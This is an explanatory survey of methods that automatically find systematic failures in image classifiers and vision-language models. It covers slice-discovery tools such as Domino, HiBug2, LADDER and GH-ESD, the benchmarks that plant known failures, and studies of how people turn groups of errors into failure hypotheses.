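# Automated discovery of systematic failures in multimodal models using language models and image generators

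## How an automated search for model failures works

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), recognises most flies, but it mislabels them as bees far more often when they are on flowers. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, found this pattern with a largely automated search. They chose the two classes, fly and bee, then used one model that makes pictures from text and another that describes pictures in words to find the link between flowers and the error.

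Researchers have since built many such searches for image classifiers, image generators and vision-language models (which take an image and text and answer in text). The model being tested is called the target model. The search looks for its systematic failures, meaning kinds of input that someone can describe in words and on which the model errs clearly more often than on comparable inputs.

### Why average accuracy and hand testing miss such failures

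Developers usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test-set pictures it gets right. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) point out that accuracy weights every picture equally and that test sets cover rare things poorly. If one fly photograph in fifty shows a flower, a classifier that gets all of those wrong can still score 98% on flies.

In medicine this can be fatal. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert during treatment. The classifiers often erred on patients without a drain. These patients form a slice, a subset of the data whose members share an attribute.

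Recent models have the same problem. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on 6,048 questions about chest X-rays. On the 432 X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL detected no cases, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. The two failing models answered "no" to all 864 questions about the condition, which was correct for half of them. Missing every collapsed lung therefore lowered each model's average accuracy by about seven points (432 of 6,048 answers).

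Testing by hand finds only the failures that someone thinks to look for. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) give this as one reason why heavily tested systems still fail after release. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) add that human testers favour the prominent objects in a scene and overlook small details. Testers also can't try every combination of image attributes. Ten attributes, such as weather, background and viewpoint, with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations.

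In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) gave 40 people with graduate-level training AdaVision, a tool that helps a person search billions of web images for a model's mistakes. Afterwards, 84.6% said they could not have found the same failures with their existing error-analysis tools. This is only the opinion of people who had just used the tool, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

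### The models that do the searching

Most searches combine several ready-made models. A language model suggests where the target model, the one being tested, might fail. An image generator makes pictures from text descriptions, and a captioner describes pictures in words. A judge, often a vision-language model, decides whether a test is valid and whether the target model's answer is wrong.

Many searches also depend on a shared encoder. The best known is CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) in one common space, so that a picture lands near the sentences that describe it. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

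cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two vectors, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A program can use it to find the photographs closest to the phrase "stop sign", group similar errors, or check whether an edited picture still fits its caption. The search can also look for failures in the encoder itself. Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of sentences that CLIP maps to nearly the same vector, such as one about a table with a few cups and one about a table with many.

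### When a failure counts as systematic

Let x be a picture, y the correct answer for it, f(x) the target model's output, and d a description such as "on a flower". Then d marks a systematic failure if

P(f(x) ≠ y | d, y) − P(f(x) ≠ y | y) > τ

The first term is the error rate over pictures that show y and match d. The second is the baseline failure rate, the error rate over ordinary pictures of y. The margin τ (tau) sets how far the first rate has to exceed the second.

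Studies agree on this comparison but differ on how large the gap must be. Wiles and colleagues require only that the first rate exceed the second, while Gao and colleagues require it to be much higher but give no number. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the conventional rule with an explicit threshold. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained models with known weak slices, they required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy. In the opening example, ResNet-50's error rate was 0.48% on generated flies and 4.11% on generated flies on flowers. That is nearly nine times as high, but the gap is less than four points, so a ten-point margin would exclude the finding.

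The baseline also varies. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a slice with everything outside it, whereas the formula above compares it with the whole class, including the slice itself. Both methods give almost the same gap when the slice is rare, but if the slice makes up half the class, comparing it with the whole class halves the measured gap.

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, instead subtract the error that even an ideal classifier would make on the same subgroup. For example, a fly in thick fog may be unrecognisable to anyone, in which case the picture is to blame for the error. Nobody can measure this ideal error directly, so they search only subgroups where the correct class should be beyond doubt and assume the ideal error there is zero.

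A single hard picture cannot satisfy the inequality, because an error rate has to be measured over many pictures. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a model fails on 20% of 50 pictures, the true rate could easily be eleven percentage points higher or lower. Low rates need far larger samples, and Wiles and colleagues generated 1.4 million pictures for the fly baseline alone. Automated searches can also produce false positives. If a program tests a thousand harmless descriptions, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking bad by luck, it will report about fifty of them.

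A high error rate in a large group may still mislead if the group includes pictures that don't match its description. Zhang and colleagues therefore score how strongly each object or region in a picture matches the description, and keep the description only if errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger.

### Four steps that most tools share

A search begins by proposing a description of images the model might get wrong. Wiles and colleagues use a captioner to describe pictures the classifier has already got wrong. AdaVision prompts a language model for conditions that would make an object, such as a stop sign, hard to see. Metzen and colleagues start from attribute lists written by experts and use an algorithm to choose combinations, so that a modest number of tests covers, for instance, every pair of values.

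The tool then obtains inputs that match the description and runs the target model on them, usually without access to the model's internals. Some tools reverse the order. Domino, for example, starts with labelled pictures and the target model's known errors, groups them, and writes the description last. Because such a description is written to fit known errors, it remains a failure hypothesis until someone tests it on new pictures.

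The last step is verification. A changed answer isn't necessarily wrong, because rewording a question can change what it asks and editing a picture can change what is true of it. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) therefore calls a suspicious output a candidate until it has been checked. A judge first decides, without seeing the target model's output, whether the altered input still has the same correct answer, and then decides whether the output is wrong. Nearly one in five candidates failed these checks, and a tool that only counted changed answers would have reported them as errors.

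### Where the pictures come from

The second step, obtaining the inputs, affects what a search can prove more than any other step. The source of the pictures also determines how the correct answer is established.

| Source | Where the correct answer comes from | What it makes easy | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing labelled data | Labels already in the dataset | Testing on real photographs at little cost | Rare inputs may be missing; the target may have trained on the data |
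| Web retrieval | People who label the results | Finding real photographs of unusual things | Off-topic results; dependence on the encoder |
| Generation | The text prompt | Any describable scene, in any quantity | Wrong or untypical pictures |
| Editing | The label of the original picture | Before-and-after comparison | Unintended changes; traces of the editing |
| Rendering | The settings of a 3D scene | Exact control over each factor | Limited realism; only the modelled factors vary |

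Metzen and colleagues note that classifiers tend to fail on subgroups that were rare in training, and a labelled test set collected in the same way will lack those subgroups too. AdaVision draws on a larger pool by retrieving images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with text. It uses CLIP to find them, and Gao and colleagues report that CLIP's results get worse as descriptions become more complex, particularly when the descriptions specify how objects relate to each other. They also doubt that the method suits medical or satellite images.

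With an image generator, the search doesn't depend on existing photographs. However, according to Metzen and colleagues, a generated image may omit the requested attribute, show the wrong class, or look unlike anything that occurs in reality. They score each subgroup by its median loss instead of the mean so that a few bad images don't dominate the result.

Editing a picture can allow a cleaner comparison, because the original serves as the control, but it is hard to change only one thing. Prabhu and colleagues observe that a single new word in a prompt can alter the whole generated picture, so they use an editing method that preserves the original's layout. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tried recent AI image editors on pictures of car interiors and found that edits could still move the driver's arms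 or shift the camera angle as a side effect.

Two recent studies control for effects of the image generator itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, made pictures that contradict expectation, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They kept a picture only if two annotators, who did not know the intended answer, both gave it. They made the ordinary comparison pictures with the same generator, so that a model could not do worse on the unexpected pictures merely because only those were synthetic. Duan and colleagues edit photographs with a model that can change colours, counts or lettering before any deliberate edit, so they compare every edited picture with a copy that has passed through the same model without a deliberate edit.

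Sorokin and colleagues used rendered 3D scenes for their main tests. Their program sets the seat belt, luggage, lighting and driver's build in each scene, and those settings supply the correct answers. To check realism, they recreated 53 scenes in a real car. The system under test was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared. This is encouraging, but the figure includes features the system read correctly in both versions, so it does not show what share of the rendered failures recurred in the real car.

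Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, values renderers because they can vary each factor independently, but concedes that they test only the factors somebody has modelled. Generators based on diffusion, the technique behind most text-to-image models, produce more realistic images but are worse at changing one factor without changing others. In Sarkar's toy generator, changing the drawing style also changed an object's size. This roughly tripled the measured effect of style on the target model's errors and reduced that of size by about two-thirds, so a flaw in the generator looked like a property of the target model.

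Any step of a search can introduce errors. A generator asked for a fly may draw a bee, and the search may then count the classifier's correct answer, "bee", as a failure. Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts, which is higher than ResNet-50's baseline failure rate on any of the three classes they studied closely (at most 0.93%). An encoder that both selects and checks the pictures will miss its own mistakes. A judge may make the same mistakes as the target model. Jain and colleagues used Qwen models to ask the questions, answer them and judge the answers during training. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the final scoring because it had no part in the training.

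Such mistakes lower a search's precision, the share of reported failures that are real. The search also misses failures that its tools can't propose or depict, which lowers its coverage, the share of real failures it finds. Each reported failure therefore needs evidence showing whether the target model or the search tools caused it.

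## Grouping errors in labelled photographs

Developers usually keep some labelled pictures out of training to check the finished classifier. This validation set gives the class of each picture, but it rarely records the weather, the camera angle or what else was in view. Slice discovery doesn't need such records. A program takes the trained classifier and the validation set and returns weak slices, which are groups of similar pictures that the classifier often gets wrong.

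### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by eye. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded, for every collapsed lung in the test set, whether the X-ray showed a drain.

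The team scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients doctors had already treated. A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the classifier did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern in a different set of patients.

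Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the slice automatically. They took the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final answer and applied k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points. They then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. A drain appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same method failed on X-rays of limbs, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Even when the grouping worked, a person had to look at the pictures to see what they had in common.

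### How Domino groups and names errors

Domino, a 2022 tool by Eyuboglu and colleagues, automatically names groups of errors as well as finding them. It first turns every picture into a vector with a shared encoder, which is CLIP for ordinary photographs. CLIP represents specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so for those the researchers trained encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

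Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a size, a centre and spread in the vector space, a typical mix of true labels, and a typical mix of answers from the classifier. The fitting procedure looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the vector of picture i, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's answer. P(Sⱼ) is the share of pictures in group j. The other three factors measure how well the picture's vector, its true label and the classifier's answer fit that group.

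The weight γ (gamma) keeps appearance from outweighing errors in the grouping, since a picture's vector has a hundred or more entries while its label and the answer are only two values. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a picture's vector is 1,000 times as probable in group A as in group B, but its label and answer together are twice as probable in B. With γ = 1, the picture is 500 times as likely to belong to A. With γ = 10, the factor of two becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which narrowly puts the picture in B. A high γ therefore produces groups that share a type of error but may have no visible theme. Groups produced with a low γ look more alike but may contain few errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise users to lower it when the groups make no sense and raise it when they contain too few mistakes.

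In the experiments, Domino fitted 25 groups and ranked them by how far the mix of answers differed from the mix of true labels. A group made up of equal numbers of flies called bees and bees called flies would score zero, even though every answer in it was wrong, because the two mixes would match. Domino makes such groups less likely by starting every group from a single kind of outcome, such as flies called bees.

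To name a group, Domino averages its vectors, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches what is left:

name = the phrase t that maximises g(t) · (z̄_group − z̄_class)

The encoder's vector for the phrase is g(t). Without the subtraction, a group of misread flies would probably just get the name "fly". The phrases come from a list made in advance. For ImageNet, the list was the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of", and for X-rays it came from physicians' reports. Domino always returns the nearest phrase, even if nothing on the list fits. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions this approach can produce.

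On 1,235 test cases with known weak slices, Domino found the slice in 36%, which was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

Researchers disagree about which model should supply the vectors. Many earlier methods used the target model's own. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to discard variation irrelevant to the class, so its vectors may no longer contain information about the condition behind the errors. An outside encoder such as CLIP may have kept that information, but it can also group pictures by features the target model never used. To avoid this, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) chose the target model's own vectors in *Slicing Through Bias*.

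In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) similarly object to names that come from an outside language model, because nothing ties those names to how the target model reached its answer. Their method works on classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the class from those concepts alone. They change one predicted concept at a time to measure which concepts lead to the wrong class. This explains errors much more directly, but only for classifiers built this way.

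### Describing the pictures before grouping them

HiBug2 avoids unreadable groups by describing pictures before grouping them, the reverse of Domino's order. Chen and colleagues have a GPT model list attributes that might matter, covering the main object, the background and the image as a whole. They show the model pairs of pictures from the dataset and ask how they differ, so that the list fits the data. The model then gives every picture one tag per attribute, for example "white" for colour. A slice is any combination of tags, so it already has a description.

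The search is difficult because there are so many combinations of tags. Thirty attributes with five tags each give about 500,000 combinations of three. HiBug2 builds combinations one tag at a time and drops any that match fewer than ten pictures. This doesn't miss any group of ten or more, because adding a tag can never make a group larger. For combinations of four tags, the search ran about 510 times as fast as checking every possibility.

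Chen and colleagues tried HiBug2 on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, counting a slice as weak if the model's accuracy on it was at least 20 percentage points below its average. They found 1,086 weak slices for ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. One of ResNet-18's weak slices was white teddy bears not holding anything, which it confused with polar bears. The slices overlap heavily because one picture matches many combinations, so the 1,086 slices may come from far fewer distinct weaknesses. Chen and colleagues compared HiBug2 with its predecessor, HiBug, indirectly, by retraining models on selected pictures. Models retrained on HiBug2's selection improved slightly more than those retrained on HiBug's.

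Tags also fix the vocabulary before the program looks at any errors. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, start from the errors instead. For each class they compute

Δ = (average vector of correctly classified pictures) − (average vector of misclassified pictures)

A linear map first converts the target model's vectors into the space of a shared encoder, where the program can compare them with text. The program then retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences closest to Δ from a stock of captions or medical reports. These sentences describe what the correctly classified pictures have and the others lack, which suits the chest-drain problem well. For collapsed lungs, several of the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes.

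GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then reads the sentences but not the pictures, and proposes attributes the classifier may depend on. It also writes test sentences for each attribute, which the encoder uses to find pictures that seem to lack it. The program then checks whether the classifier makes more errors on those pictures. The classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in X-rays with chest tubes and 31% in those without. LADDER uses the encoder's similarity scores to identify which X-rays show a tube, so the exact gap depends partly on the encoder.

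Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with Domino and with Facts, a method that first trains the classifier to rely more on misleading cues and then groups its errors. They used precision@10, which takes the ten pictures placed most firmly in a reported group and measures the share that belong to the known weak slice. LADDER scored 50% higher than the other two on medical images. Its lead is less consistent on ordinary photographs. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison, LADDER scored 0.86 on bird pictures and 0.85 on celebrity faces, below Domino's 1.00 and 0.90, but it beat Domino on a third set, in which objects appeared in misleading surroundings. LADDER's performance also depends on the quality of its text. On chest X-rays, it worked better with real radiology reports than with descriptions written by a vision-language model.

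GH-ESD, a December 2025 tool by Zhang and colleagues, deals with models that locate objects in a picture or trace their outlines. It analyses single objects or regions, because a detector may miss only one of twenty cars in a street photograph. Many of these errors also depend on relations that tags express badly. For example, the tag "occluded" doesn't distinguish a bicycle behind a person from a bicycle behind a tree.

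GH-ESD writes its failure hypotheses as full phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some come from a language model that knows only the task, and others from descriptions of regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then looks at each region and answers whether the phrase applies. The program turns its preference between the two answers into a score:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

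z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". To test whether errors rise with c, the program takes the regions with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line within each of many short stretches. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line's slope exceeds a set threshold. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected a hypothesis about very distant cars, because errors on those cars showed no consistent trend.

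A stretch may contain as few as five regions, and choosing the steepest of many lines tends to pick out flukes. However, Zhang and colleagues tried a rank-correlation test that requires statistical significance. It performed about equally well, and its results held up after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

On a benchmark of real detector errors that the same team had assembled, GH-ESD reached a precision@10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. It also reported far fewer slices, 102 against 3,666. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, matched 74% of GH-ESD's slices to a known failure, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. The same model had written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have favoured familiar wording. The precision@10 figures do not have this problem, because human annotators decided which objects belonged to each slice.

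Hypotheses that the language model proposed from the task alone reached 0.62, while those drawn from the dataset reached only 0.21. Most of GH-ESD's success on this benchmark therefore came from difficulties that a language model could anticipate without seeing the data. The three researchers who defined the benchmark's failures may have found the same difficulties easiest to recognise.

### What existing photographs can and cannot show

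All four tools work on real photographs with known labels, so an image generator cannot have caused any of the target model errors they count. This is the main strength of the approach.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search still cannot find failures under conditions that the validation set lacks. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give developers a false sense of security.

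HiBug2 predicts further weak slices by swapping one tag in a known weak slice for a similar tag, or by asking GPT to suggest tag combinations that might cause errors. ResNet-18's accuracy on the predicted slices was 7.6% below its overall accuracy with the first method and 18.4% with the second. Developers can use these predictions to decide which pictures to collect next, but confirming them still requires labelled pictures.

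Rare conditions are hard to find even when the data include them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applied Domino's method to chest X-ray classifiers with planted weaknesses. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, and the affected group made up 20% of a 300-image test set. With vectors based only on the X-rays' technical records, more than half of the runs returned no valid group. When the researchers raised the group's share to 30%, results improved for every type of vector they tried.

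Small groups also produce false alarms. If a classifier is right on 78% of pictures, as Chen and colleagues found for ResNet-18 before retraining, a random group of ten has about a 5% chance of containing five or fewer correct answers. HiBug2 would report such a group because it accepts groups of ten and requires a gap of 20 points. A gap that large would almost never occur in a random group of a hundred. Konforti and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking very small groups lower.

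A stronger safeguard is to look for groups in one part of the data and test them on another. *SubROC* (2025) does this for classifiers with two possible answers. It compares each suspicious group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of groups tested. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes a correction that prioritizes the groups most likely to be real problems. Splitting the data may leave a rare group with too few pictures in either part.

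Even a real slice with an accurate name may not reveal the cause of the failures. In the experiment with corrupted labels, Liu and colleagues had planted the weakness in X-rays taken from the front, but the word "portable" stood out in the reports of the failing cases. The word was a useful clue because portable machines usually take frontal X-rays, but a developer who blamed the machines would have been wrong.

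Olesen and colleagues grouped X-rays to investigate why classifiers detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. Earlier studies had found this difference even after training on equal numbers of men and women. The groups on which the classifier performed best and worst contained different proportions of X-rays with chest drains. In one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women without one. The researchers suspected that the classifier's reliance on drains explained the difference between the sexes.

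They tested this by drawing a new test set in which drains were equally common in men and women. The gap went from highly significant (p < 0.001) to not statistically significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains account for much of the gap, though it does not prove that no difference remains. The groups also differed in which other diseases the patients had, and the team did not test that explanation separately. Patients with drains may also differ from other patients in ways the records do not show.

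The same study found a possible new shortcut for atelectasis, a condition in which part of a lung loses its air. Among X-rays without the condition, heart monitor cables appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst group and 10% of a sample from the best group. Among X-rays with the condition, the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst group's sample and 99% of the best group's. We would expect both results if the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease. However, the shortcut remains a failure hypothesis, because Olesen and colleagues, who are not radiologists, labelled the cables themselves and did not repeat the balancing test.

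## Checking the groups: planted failures and human readers

Nobody has a complete list of the ways an ordinary classifier fails, so researchers can't tell how many weak groups a search has missed. To test a search against known failures, they plant some by training a classifier to do badly on certain kinds of pictures. They then run the search on that classifier and compare the reported groups with the kinds they chose.

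The comparison makes it possible to measure the search's coverage and precision. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define both in terms of sets of pictures. Let F be all the test pictures that belong to one planted failure, and G a group that the search reports. G matches F if at least 80% of the group comes from the planted failure:

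|G ∩ F| / |G| ≥ 0.8

F counts as found if its matching groups G₁, G₂, … together contain at least 80% of it:

|(G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ …) ∩ F| / |F| ≥ 0.8

Suppose a classifier fails on zebras, and the test set has 100 of them. A tool reports 45 zebras with people as one group and 40 zebras without people as another. Neither group is large enough alone, but together they contain 85 of the 100 zebras, so the failure counts as found. Coverage is the fraction of planted failures that the tool finds. Precision is the fraction of reported groups that match a planted failure.

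Measuring precision requires a complete list of the classifier's weaknesses, just as measuring coverage does. If the classifier has a weakness that nobody planted, the score will count a correct report of it as a false alarm.

### Domino's 1,235 test cases

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino, which groups pictures by their CLIP vectors and type of error, on 1,235 cases with known weak slices. Each case has a labelled dataset, a model and a record of which items belong to the slice. The data include ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

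The team created weak slices in three ways. For a rare slice, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they chose data in which the class usually appeared with something else, as collapsed lungs do with chest drains, so that the model might learn the wrong cue. For a mislabelled slice, they mislabelled 1% to 30% of a subclass.

A model trained this way may also have a weakness the team did not intend, and a tool that found that weakness instead of the planted one would get no credit. The team therefore added simulated models, which are programs that give wrong answers at chosen rates. Their errors outside the planted slice are random, so there is probably no other systematic weakness to find.

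The score is precision@10, based on each group's top ten pictures. For each planted slice, the framework uses the best score among all the groups a tool reports, so extra groups don't lower the tool's score. The 36% of slices that Domino found therefore measures coverage, despite the score's name. It doesn't measure how many of Domino's other groups were false alarms.

The tests also help show whether a tool should use the target model's own vectors or those of an outside encoder. On photographs, with trained models, CLIP's vectors beat the target model's own by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a misleading cue has to represent that cue. On those slices, simply sorting the pictures by their true label and the classifier's answer also beat Domino's grouping.

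Finding a group and naming it are separate tasks. Domino's top-ranked phrase was the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. In the detailed results, which cover only photographs and accept synonyms, the top phrase was right for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of mislabelled ones. The right name was among the top ten phrases for about half of the slices, but a developer would have to pick it out from the others.

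### What makes a planted failure hard to find

According to Plumb and colleagues, benchmarks such as Domino's planted only one failure in each model, which makes the search easier. Their benchmark, SpotCheck, plants up to three. It uses simple generated pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in features such as size, colour and texture. A ResNet-18 classifier is trained to tell whether a picture contains a square. Each planted failure is a type of picture, such as those with both a square and a circle. Training pictures of that type carry the wrong label, so the classifier learns to get them wrong.

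The researchers knew every feature that could vary, so they could check for failures they had not planted. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the planted failures and almost always wrong inside them.

Plumb and colleagues also introduced a search tool, PlaneSpot. It takes the target model's vectors for pictures of one class and compresses each to two numbers, which makes clusters easier to find. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, then fits a mixture model to group the pictures. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, so a group of only two pictures, both misclassified, doesn't automatically come first.

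The team compared PlaneSpot with Domino and two older tools, Spotlight and Barlow, in 100 experiments. They then repeated the comparison on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, using planted failures such as "elephants with people".

| Tool | Coverage on synthetic pictures | False reports on synthetic pictures | Coverage on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
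| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false-report figures make the tools look better than they are, because they leave out every experiment in which a tool found none of the planted failures. The team could not calculate this figure for photographs because they knew only the failures they had planted.

Every tool did much worse on photographs, even though the team lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. The ranking of Domino and Spotlight also reversed, and further experiments showed that this was partly because Domino uses CLIP. Plumb and colleagues suspect that CLIP suits COCO because it was trained on similar photographs. If so, a tool's coverage depends partly on how closely its encoder's training data resembles the pictures being tested.

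Coverage fell for all four tools as the number of planted failures rose. The tools often merged separate failures into one group. All except Spotlight also did worse on narrowly defined failures, which occur in fewer pictures. Every tool did poorly on failures that depended on the square's position.

The settings mattered too. Two settings of Spotlight performed almost equally well on average but differed clearly on broad and narrow failures. The team had tuned each tool on 20 experiments with known answers, which a developer searching for unknown failures can't do.

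Failures that come from wrong labels may also differ from those that arise naturally, and Plumb and colleagues leave this question open. With photographs, the classifiers learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 experiments, and they were less likely to learn narrow failures when the team planted several. The coverage figures come from those 65 experiments, so they give more weight to broad failures, which are easier to find.

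The size of a planted failure matters as well. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test on models that predict medical outcomes from patient data, without images. A language model examined 24 of these models three times each and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 successes out of 24. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of its type.

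### Failures defined by experts

GESD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built to test GH-ESD, uses real errors instead of planted ones. The team ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, on about 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the pooled errors and described 42 recurring failures, 21 each for detection and segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each failure.

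Finally, the team replaced every wrong answer outside those 42 failures with the right one. This makes the list of failures complete, so coverage is well defined. But it also erases any real failure the three researchers overlooked, so a tool gets credit only for rediscovering the failures they found.

GH-ESD, which tests written failure hypotheses against individual objects, had its highest precision@10 on segmentation, at 0.805. It had a perfect score on 8 of the 21 segmentation failures and zero on one, in which the model missed surfboards on land. On detection, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that GH-ESD's descriptions matched 90% of the failures, compared with 71% for HiBug2's combinations of tags.

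These coverage figures depend on the rule for matching descriptions. Zhang and colleagues point out that one tool may split a failure into several parts while another reports it as a single failure. A longer list is also more likely to contain a match, and HiBug2's list was about 36 times as long as GH-ESD's.

### From a group of pictures to a statement in words

A company that knows its detector misses stop signs in snow can collect more photographs of snowy roads. A folder of missed stop signs is less useful until someone works out what the pictures have in common. That proposed pattern is a failure hypothesis, and it can be wrong even if every picture in the folder shows a real error.

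In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people manage this step. They trained a ResNet-18 model on COCO photographs without planting any failures, then used Domino and PlaneSpot to produce 40 groups of pictures covering five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they added 20 random samples of the model's errors.

The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 20 pictures from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups. For each group, they wrote down where they thought the model underperformed. Three participants reviewed each group, which gave 180 hypotheses in total.

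To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description. They then looked through the top results and kept up to 40 that matched. The hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on typical photographs of the object. The researchers left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

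Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that Domino helps, although more than a quarter of the hypotheses from its groups were wrong. The test may also have favoured Domino, because Domino used CLIP to form its groups and the researchers used CLIP to choose which photographs to try first. They checked that those photographs matched the description, but matching photographs that CLIP ranked lower might have given a different error rate. The results also provide little evidence about rare conditions, since a hypothesis needed at least 15 matching photographs to count.

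The participants also marked which of the 20 pictures fitted their hypothesis. The number that fitted had almost no relation to whether the hypothesis was correct (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.60). When at least 15 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. Many earlier studies, by contrast, had treated a coherent group, in which most pictures fit one description, as a sign that a tool worked.

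This happens because the tools select for errors. A group is coherent if most of its pictures fit the description, which means P(description | group) is high. A hypothesis is correct if the model fails on many of the pictures that fit the description, including those outside the group, which means P(error | description) is high. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a dataset has 1,000 photographs of zebras with people, and the model gets 900 right. A tool may return only the 100 it gets wrong. Every picture in that group shows a zebra with people, but the model's error rate on all such pictures is only 10%.

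People also interpret the same group differently. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three readers gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time, as with "broccoli on pizza", and all three descriptions differed for 30% of the groups. Any 20 photographs of giraffes may share several features, such as trees, distance from the camera and a partly hidden animal. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people notice different features because they have different prior knowledge. A group may also combine two failures, as often happened in SpotCheck, so two readers who disagree could both be partly right.

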